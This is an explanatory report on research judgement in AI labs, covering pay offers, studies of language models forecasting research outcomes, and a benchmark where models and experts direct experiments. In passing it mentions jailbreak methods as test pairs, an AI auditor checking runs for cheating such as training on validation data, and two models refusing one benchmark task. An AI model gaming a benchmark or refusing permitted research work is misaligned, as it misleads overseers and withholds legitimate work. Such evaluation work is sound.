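Shared experiment logs let people learn from runs they had no part in. Marin's public logs include its failures, which is useful because published papers mostly describe ideas that worked. Newcomers can also use logs to practise predicting results. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs. A newcomer could guess the better dataset in each pair and check the answers, getting more feedback in a few days than from years of main runs. But a log that records only settings and results won't show why someone chose an experiment over the alternatives.

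A playbook also gives the reasons, and condenses many experiences into a few rules. Readers then have to recognise the exceptions. For example, QK-norm was an exception to Hugging Face's rule against adopting untested changes.

Formulas, such as the rules for scaling learning rates, need the least judgement from their users. They can also outperform experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical methods such as simple statistical formulas. The mechanical methods were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8.

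Another study built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians weighed 11 personality test scores when diagnosing patients. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the weights more consistently.

A laboratory might likewise get better predictions from a formula fitted to its best researcher's ratings than from the researcher. But Kahneman and Klein list strict requirements for such formulas, including the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Choosing learning rates comes close to meeting these requirements, but choosing research problems doesn't, because there is no agreement on which variables matter and the most valuable ideas may not resemble any past ones.

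Hiring brings in a person's judgement without anyone having to put it into words. Reka's team, for example, relied on what it had learned in earlier jobs. But a hire only moves the judgement from one company to another, and the new colleague still has to teach others before more people have it.

### When the path is already known

Members of OpenAI's team claimed in the video about GPT-4.5 that a handful of people could now retrain a model at GPT-4's level. If they are right, much of the judgement that went into GPT-4 is no longer needed to reproduce it, because the choices of architecture, data and settings are now in OpenAI's code and records.

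In the earlier example of ten independent decisions, a researcher who gets each one right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of success. If past work has settled eight of them, the chance rises to 64%, which is well above the 35% of a researcher who is right 90% of the time but has to make all ten.

The claim is still testimony about a hypothetical project. The handful of people would presumably be experienced OpenAI staff using software and computing systems that many others had built, so it doesn't follow that any small team could do the same. Retraining an old model also takes less judgement than deciding what to try next. The scarce skill may always be judgement about decisions that nobody has yet turned into a recipe.

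### What the pay offers show

In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). The reported package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on language models, was more than $200 million. Median pay for a Meta research scientist was around $400,000 a year, so the largest reported package was worth almost 190 times as much per year.

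The figures are disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, report that a researcher Meta had recruited and comments from a leaked Meta meeting both contradicted this, although Meta did offer multi-million-dollar packages. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts at least 16 scientists and engineers Meta hired from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI, and says none of the ten was offered $300 million. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said many of the reported numbers were inaccurate but acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people".

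Even the highest figure wouldn't mean that anyone's judgement was hundreds of times better than an ordinary researcher's. A company can afford to pay up to:

(the person's effect − the next-best candidate's effect) × the value of what they affect

Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. At a company with that budget, a $75 million annual salary would pay for itself if the person made the compute 0.8% more productive than the next-best candidate would. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025), the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that if the right person raised Meta's profit, which was $62.4 billion in 2024, by 10%, or about $6 billion, paying them $100 million would be too little. He adds that nobody yet knows how valuable AI will be, so it isn't obvious whether these people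 are overpaid or underpaid.

The offers are evidence that employers believed candidates differed, but inside knowledge is a strong alternative to research judgement as the explanation. Of the 11 recruits on a list that Meta published, seven had worked at OpenAI and would have known which of its experiments had failed. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind paid some researchers their full salaries for six to 12 months while barring them from joining competitors. This makes sense if their knowledge loses much of its value within a year. But judgement also fades in Sourbut's model, so the practice fits both explanations.

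Engineering skill surely accounts for part of the pay. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told The Washington Post that top people need to be strong software engineers and mathematicians who can also work on giant computer systems. Few companies have such systems, which limits who can learn these skills. Access to compute also makes researchers more productive once they are hired. Zuckerberg described having the most compute per researcher as an advantage for both the work and recruitment. A researcher with an impressive record may simply have had more chances to run experiments.

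Amy Anton, a recruiter who used to hire for Google DeepMind, said companies pay famous researchers so much partly because they attract others, as a star quarterback does. Meta could therefore have gained from hiring a famous researcher whose judgement was no better than average.

Luck is hard to rule out when a researcher has worked on only a few large runs. Suppose one researcher in ten is excellent and succeeds with 80% of large bets, while the rest succeed with 50%. A researcher who succeeded with three bets out of three would have only a 31% chance of being excellent. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance tend to become overconfident, and a company that hires people for a few famous successes could overestimate their skill in the same way.

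Reka's team did well with much less compute than the largest laboratories, which is some evidence that compute isn't the full explanation. But its co-founder Yi Tay brought experience from Google, and outsiders can't tell how much of that was judgement and how much was memory of Google's results. To separate judgement from other explanations, researchers would have to attempt the same new problems with the same compute, without relying on their own coding. Jaffe and Sherburn set up such a test with 24 experts, but a small group chosen for relevant experience can't show how rare good judgement is among researchers in general.

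## Can language models judge research ideas before they are tested?

A language model is trained on far more papers than any researcher could read, so it might learn research judgement from other people's results without running experiments. To test this, researchers give models descriptions of ideas and ask which is better, or how well an idea will do. They compare the answers with the ideas' measured results in some tests, and with measures of opinion, such as expert ratings or citation counts, in others.

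Measured results are objective, but they exist only for ideas that someone can score on a benchmark. Tests that use them are therefore a poor measure of problem selection, because someone has already chosen the problem. People can give opinions on whether a problem is worth working on, but they may be wrong.

### Predicting which method wins

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025; not the Wen and colleagues who compared optimisers) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. A pair might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. Both methods came from the same paper, so its authors had compared them under similar conditions. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks. After students checked the test pairs against the original papers, 1,585 remained.

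OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9%, even with a tool that searched older papers. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score to 77%.

To get a pair right, a model had to pick the winner twice, once with the ideas in each order. So:

score = share of pairs with the same answer in both orders × accuracy on those pairs

A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25% (0.5 × 0.5), and one that always picked the first idea would score zero. Wen and colleagues describe models without the extra training as no better than random guessing. But a model that answered consistently on 80% of pairs, and was right on 65% of those, would also score 52%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some judgement even without the extra training, but its sensitivity to order hid it.

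For comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system. Using only the best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, raised the human accuracy to 60%.

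Those percentages are 22, 29 and 27 pairs out of 45. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 34% to 63%, so the result doesn't show that experts have no judgement. They also judged summaries of other people's methods, whereas in their own projects they would know the code and the earlier results. However, the scoring favoured them, because they answered each pair only once and could expect 50% from guessing. The system was probably better at this task, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

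The model could score well simply because its training data contained the results. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and the search tool could find only papers from before then. The researchers also tested the system on 33 ideas that had never been online. These came from an earlier project in which people spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, and a language model had written about half of them. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of the 33 cases (63.6%).

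Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If most did not, always picking the baseline could have done just as well.

Publication bias is harder to remove than leakage. Authors tend to publish a method when it beats the alternatives, so a model could learn to recognise the paper's own method instead of judging which idea is better. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts. The system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference.

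They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other superficial features, such as mathematical complexity, and kept 289 for testing. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs in which the winning idea had more of the feature, and 68.5% of pairs in which it had less. They call this robust, but the gap of about 13 points looks to me like some reliance on such cues. A few of the cues may be legitimate, since a more specialised method might work better on its own task.

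### A smaller model and a harder test

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models on a similar task. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods on public benchmarks. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the same answer when the two ideas were swapped. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5, which was not trained on the task, scored 61.1%.

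The pairs did not include near-ties, which would be the hardest to judge. The trained model was right on 71% of the closest remaining pairs and about 85% of the others.

The first test was also not a true forecast, because the training and test ideas came from similar years. The model could learn from later papers which kinds of method the field had come to favour and use that to judge older ideas. Mule and colleagues therefore built a second test from 705 pairs outside NLP, in areas such as speech synthesis, reported in 2024 or later. Their best model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The second test covered new fields, used later results and included near-ties, which the first had excluded, so it isn't clear which change lowered the scores.

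Mule and colleagues also tested their models on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, where the best one scored 67.5%. They compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without fine-tuning, but the fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77%. Qwen3 also came out in 2025, so its training data may have included some of the results.

The model that did best on both outside tests was trained to give reasons, and it often justified a choice by calling one idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods usually rank higher on a leaderboard, so a model can predict some rankings correctly by picking the idea that sounds newer. This does not help a laboratory choose between two new ideas of its own.

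### Predicting the size of an effect

A team deciding what to run also wants to know how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the new score on eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions.

For each of the eight tasks, the researchers started with a middling solution. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four results. Three models did this on every task, which gave 8 × 3 × 12 = 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable. To get failures as well as successes, the researchers asked for half the ideas to make the score worse while still looking sensible. They ran each idea once.

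Five models then received the existing code, its score, the idea and the edited code, and predicted the new score. Because the tasks use different measures, the researchers expressed each score change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so its square root serves as ρ in the earlier formula for picking the best idea. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, for each σ of actual change.

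| Model | R² | Correlation | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 69% |

When a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of effects. This is true of the largest changes, but any forecaster with incomplete information should underestimate those. If each prediction were the expected effect given the available information, the slope of predicted against actual effects would equal R², but all five slopes are higher.

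Looking at it from the other direction is more useful, because a team sees the prediction first:

average actual change per σ of predicted change = R² ÷ slope

If anything, the models' predictions are too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, a team should expect about 0.8σ (0.49 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.80), and when Kimi K3 predicts the same gain, about 0.62σ.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so a few extreme results can change these figures a lot.

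Predicting the results of two of the ideas took different kinds of knowledge. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza had succeeded, and one idea added a column with the giver's username, where known. Presumably only successful requests have a giver, so the column reveals the answer. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had predicted a drop. In the dog breed task, an idea made a penalty on large weights ten times stronger in one part of the model. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. The first prediction required noticing that the new column revealed the answer. The second required knowing how a network would train, which is closer to what a frontier laboratory needs.

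Proposing an idea also involves predicting that it will work. When asked for improvements, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%.

The three strongest models predicted better when they reasoned for longer, which suggests they were doing more than recalling familiar answers. But the competitions are old and public, and the models were probably trained on discussions of them. Each run also lasted at most 15 minutes. Because the researchers ran each idea only once, some of the error is unpredictable noise, and the highest achievable R² is unknown.

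### Letting a model choose what to run

Even a mediocre forecast can save compute if it takes little compute to make. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added such forecasts to a research agent, a program that repeatedly writes code for a machine learning task, runs it and tries to improve it. Normally the agent wrote one new version at a time and ran it. In the modified agent, a language model wrote 15 versions and compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

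The test covered 20 tasks, with ten attempts per task, each given 24 hours on one GPU. A score of 0 is the worst result any agent achieved, and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By a model's judgement alone | 0.711 |
| By a model's judgement after small pilot runs | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

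The last row is an upper limit, because the researchers didn't count the time spent on the 14 rejected versions. Judgement alone captured about 42% of the possible gain, and judgement with pilot runs captured about 70%. The pilot runs counted towards the 24 hours and slowed the agent down at first, but the better choices more than made up for the lost time. With either method, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what the ordinary agent achieved in 24.

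Foster and colleagues found early on that their models were unreliable at predicting actual scores, so they asked only for rankings. An idea that scores badly at first can still be the best one to build on, so when they tested the rankings on old runs, they counted a version as better if it, or anything later developed from it, reached the higher score. This method is biased towards versions that started well, because the old agent had spent more time developing them.

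Most tests of prediction reward a model for picking the idea most likely to succeed, which may not be the most useful one to test. A more useful experiment may be one that is unlikely to work but would bring a large gain if it did, or one that settles a question whatever the result.

### Agreeing with experts

Many proposals have no score to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used proposals for AI safety research, which often concerns systems that don't exist yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their ratings.

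Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and rated the two proposals at least 2 points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

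Baig and colleagues then checked these answers against the ratings of the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. For each proposal they drew one of those two researchers' ratings at random, and the higher-rated proposal matched the answer 77% of the time. This figure may slightly understate agreement, because the ratings of the two proposals could come from different people, one stricter than the other. On the 50 pairs where they could use a single other researcher's ratings of both proposals, agreement was 83%.

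The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others all scored close enough to 50% that their results could be due to chance. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's lead is uncertain.

Some of Fable 5's errors came from how the test was set up. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, much worse than guessing. The models seem to have favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The gap between 60% and 77% is therefore partly a failure to follow instructions, and the gap in judgement may be smaller.

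The human figure applies only to pairs that one expert found clear-cut, while the hardest decisions in a laboratory are more like the pairs the filter removed. The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low at first. About 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. An experiment could settle whether a technique works but not how much novelty should count, so a model's low score on disagreements of the latter kind may only reflect a different weighting of the criteria.

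Agreeing with experts doesn't make a model accurate, because a model trained to copy them perfectly would also copy their mistakes. The NLP experts who judged ideas for Wen and colleagues agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, but the majority was right about half the time.

### Using citations as the answer

Citations are a free alternative to expensive expert ratings. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) is a small test that uses descriptions of 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning, with the results removed. Models compare the papers in pairs, and *TastyBench* scores the resulting ranking against the number of citations each paper gained per month.

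Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that only citations mattered. The test has no human baseline, and its creators consider citation speed a flawed measure because it may reflect an author's fame or access to compute. The test also includes only successful published papers, each with at least 20 citations, so it can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail.

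In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training a model on citations. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, and one had significantly more citations than the other. Their model, Scientific Judge, read both titles and abstracts, wrote out some reasoning, and picked the paper it predicted had more citations.

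The training method was reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model produced several answers, and each earned a reward r of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The program then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the model gradually adopts the kinds of reasoning that lead it to pick the more cited paper.

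The accuracy of the best version, which has 30 billion parameters, rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, later than any it had trained on. The improvement was still 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same academic or covered very similar topics, so the model had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

Still, the abstracts usually say how well the method worked. TastyBench removed the results, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. Scientific Judge predicts how people will receive a finished paper, which is easier than judging an idea before anyone has tried it.

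Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. It generated several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. In comparisons by three other language models, the trained model's ideas beat those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time.

Most of that gain didn't depend on citations. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that wasn't trained on citations, the new ideas won 73% of the time. Nobody tested any of the ideas in an experiment, so the models may mostly have learned to write proposals that other models rate highly.

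Even a perfect forecast of citations would be only partly useful to a laboratory. Researchers cite work they can use, including datasets, surveys and popular benchmarks, but a laboratory wants changes that improve its own main run, and it may keep the best of those secret.

### What a model can learn from records

The main evidence that judgement can be learned from records comes from the two fine-tuned predictors. GPT-4.1 gained 25 points after fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs, which would take a person years to read. Both groups also found that models learned more easily from results alone than from explanations. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning as well as the answers, its score fell to about 48%. Mule and colleagues trained a model that reasoned and still scored 71%, but they needed reinforcement learning to do it, and the model scored below the version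 that only named a winner. Models that only name a winner resemble the experts who can recognise a good idea but can't say why, and they give a colleague who disagrees no reasoning to dispute.

Outdated knowledge seems to limit how much a model can learn from fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ends in 2021, rose only from 45% to 53.7% after fine-tuning on the same pairs as GPT-4.1. It is also a weaker model in other ways, so its older training data may not be the only reason.

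The failures missing from published papers are probably a bigger problem. A company's logs also include the ablations that didn't work, with the exact code and settings. *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, a concurrent paper cited by Bansal and colleagues, found that records of past experiments improved models' predictions. A model trained on a frontier laboratory's logs might therefore do considerably better than any of the models here.

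A model trained on a laboratory's logs would also inherit the laboratory's blind spots. If the staff drop every idea that fails in a proxy run, the model will learn to do the same. To fix this, the laboratory would have to test some rejected ideas in larger training runs, using compute on experiments that its researchers expect to fail.

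## TasteVal: models and experts directing the same experiments

Researchers need experimental taste not only to judge ideas on paper, but also to interpret each result and decide what to run next before their compute runs out. To measure this, Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research gave 20 language models and 24 human experts the same problems, hardware and AI assistant to write the code, and published the results as a preprint in October 2026. They keep the problems secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the problems.

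### Separating judgement from coding

When one AI agent does a whole research project, a poor result may come from bad ideas or bad code. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divided the work. The Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

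For this to work, the Coder must not add any research judgement. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and reports what was missing. Its reports may not suggest a next step or explain why something worked. Two other instances of Opus 4.8 check the exchange. One rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate low-level code, and the other sends back reports that contain advice or reveal scores on the hidden test set. The Researcher gets scores only from a separate validation set.

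The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and protecting models against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one example task that they did not use in the test. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selected tokens. The score is the model's loss, averaged over the nine languages with equal weight.

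The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An obvious first experiment is to give each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text 4.6 times. The Researcher then has to decide whether to try fewer repetitions, filter out menus and spam, or change the order of the documents. The Researcher can't try everything, because a run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Forty GPU-hours is about a seventh of what Hugging Face used for one of its 1-billion-parameter ablations. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 GPU-hours, so only the 120-hour limit restricts how long a model can reason.

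### The experts

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford, and had done research related to their task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

At least two experts attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt on each, so a typical expert would score below it. Tasks had three experts on average, and if their results followed a bell curve, the best of three would be expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Each model's score, by contrast, is an average over six runs per task.

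Other parts of the set-up may have held the experts back. They had to learn how to instruct an unfamiliar Coder. In the attempts that set the baseline, an average of 5.6 experiments per run failed the description check, mostly because the descriptions were too vague. But these rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as runs went on. Because the experts couldn't use AI help, the test also doesn't measure how well an expert and a model would do together.

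### Calculating a compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn put all scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline's final result gets 1. They then calculate:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours ÷ model's GPU-hours, for the same score

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. Whoever finished lower counts as having used all 40 hours, and the other counts as having used only the hours it took to first reach that score.

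Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. If a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If another model finishes at 0.8 after 40 hours and the expert reached 0.8 after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The average over runs and tasks is a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

The rule can exaggerate small differences. Suppose an expert and a model both make their last improvement at 25 hours and finish with almost equal scores. If the model is slightly ahead, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6, and if it is slightly behind, its multiplier is 25 ÷ 40 = 0.63. Averaging over dozens of runs removes much of this effect, but a multiplier close to 1 is still weak evidence.

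The direct comparison also fails for models far from the experts' level. A very weak model may never match even the expert's first submission, and the comparison doesn't measure how far a very strong one exceeds the expert's best score. So Jaffe and Sherburn compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. They estimate the conversion rates from models that can be compared with both references, and these rates vary up to ninefold between tasks. The headline result for the best model, Opus 5.5, is therefore partly a comparison with Opus 5.0. When they compared every model directly with the experts, the recent trend barely changed.

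### The results

The performance multiplier in this table is the final score, whatever compute the Researcher needed to reach it.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
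| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven gives almost the same multipliers.

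Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's result. Among frontier models, the compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. A statistical test places the change at the release of GPT-5.2. The faster pace remains without the two newest models. The performance multiplier shows no significant acceleration and has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

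TasteVal also tested whether splitting the work had hidden some of the models' ability. Opus 4.8 attempted the tasks alone, writing its own code, and got a compute multiplier of 0.80, compared with 0.84 as a Researcher. It did about three times as many training runs alone, at roughly half the price. An AI auditor checked every run for forbidden methods, such as training on the validation set. It found none in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest effort setting, so cheating doesn't explain the best results.

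### Why only one measure accelerates

The two trends can be consistent if extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of a Researcher's compute adds 0.15 to the final score. A model with a performance multiplier of P then has:

compute multiplier = 2^((P − 1) / 0.15)

The formula gives 0.03 for GPT-4, 0.11 for GPT-5, 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 1.91 for Opus 5.5, all fairly close to the measured values. But it fits some models badly. For example, it gives 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, which finished with a score of 0.37, and that is less than half the measured 0.12.

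A performance multiplier that doubles every 14.6 months grows by nearly 5% a month. At GPT-4's level, that adds about 0.01 to the score each month, so by the formula, the compute multiplier doubles about every 14 months. At the experts' level, the same percentage growth adds nearly 0.05 a month, so the compute multiplier doubles about every 3 months.

The value of 0.15 comes from the same results it is meant to explain, so the match doesn't prove the explanation. But it shows that the acceleration doesn't require models to have started improving faster in December 2025. Steady growth in final scores could produce it as models approach a level where further gains take experts a lot of compute.

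The saving in compute would be just as real, but its rate of growth would depend on how quickly returns diminish on these tasks. If doubling the compute added 0.30 to the score instead of 0.15, the same progress in final scores would make the compute multiplier at the experts' level double about every 6 months.

### How people and models worked

The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled about five, while Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one. The experts usually tested one change per experiment. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into a single experiment and rarely abandoned an idea unless the code was faulty. The median expert asked another AI assistant 28 questions about the Coder's progress. Models asked none in about a third of their runs and a median of four in the rest.

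In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure seed noise and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant.

This may have done Fable 5.1 little harm because the tasks have little scoring noise and give quick feedback. A wrong conclusion wastes at most a few GPU-hours, and the next score may reveal the mistake. In a frontier lab, a change wrongly judged to be an improvement could end up in the main run, where its effect would be hard to isolate.

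Newer models make better use of a long run. Older ones such as OpenAI's o1 often found one workable solution and then only adjusted its hyperparameters. After 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, GPT-5 still found improvements in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1.

### No invented methods

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the solutions were. They used Claude Fable 5, with access to the web, to sort 540 final submissions by 18 models into four classes:

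- Tuned: a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of known methods.
- Modified: at least one known method with a change to its structure.
- Invented: at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ideas. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission in 30.

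The experts invented nothing either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty GPU-hours may be too few to develop a new method, or combining known methods may be the best way to get a high score on these tasks. Either way, TasteVal can't show whether models would find something as important as the transformer. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that changes that large may matter most in the long run.

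### Thinking longer and predicting results

A model can compensate for limited compute by thinking more between experiments. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest setting, so it got about 2.2 times as much from its compute when it thought longer. This supports the larger of the estimates Forethought's respondents gave for better experimental design. However, the intervals for the low and highest settings overlap, and low effort may be an unfairly weak baseline.

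In another version, Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, it needed 1.38 times less compute than at the highest ordinary setting, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Total cost rose by 53%. The model searched the literature more widely, set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, as Neel Nanda advises people to do.

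Accurate predictions would save compute directly, because a Researcher could skip any experiment with a known outcome. To test this ability, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments by people and models from four of the tasks. A model saw each experiment's description and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, then predicted the new validation score. The measure of error was:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| ÷ average change between earlier scores

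They capped each error at 2 so that a few very large errors wouldn't dominate the average. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. After repeating 24 experiments nine times each to measure the noise, they estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211.

The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. Their error is falling by about 0.05 a year, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Models have therefore become much better at directing experiments, while their predictions of the results have improved more slowly. This may be because directing experiments depends partly on choosing useful ones and responding well to surprises, or because a small gain in prediction saves a lot of compute.

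### Is it only optimising a metric?

One objection is that TasteVal measures how well a Researcher optimises a metric, which is narrower than research judgement. Every task comes with a reliable score, so the Researcher only has to find changes that raise it. Many of the hardest decisions in building a large model have no such score. The SmolLM3 team, for example, had to realise that something was wrong while the loss was falling normally. When experts disagreed about Marin's loss spikes, no quick test could show who was right.

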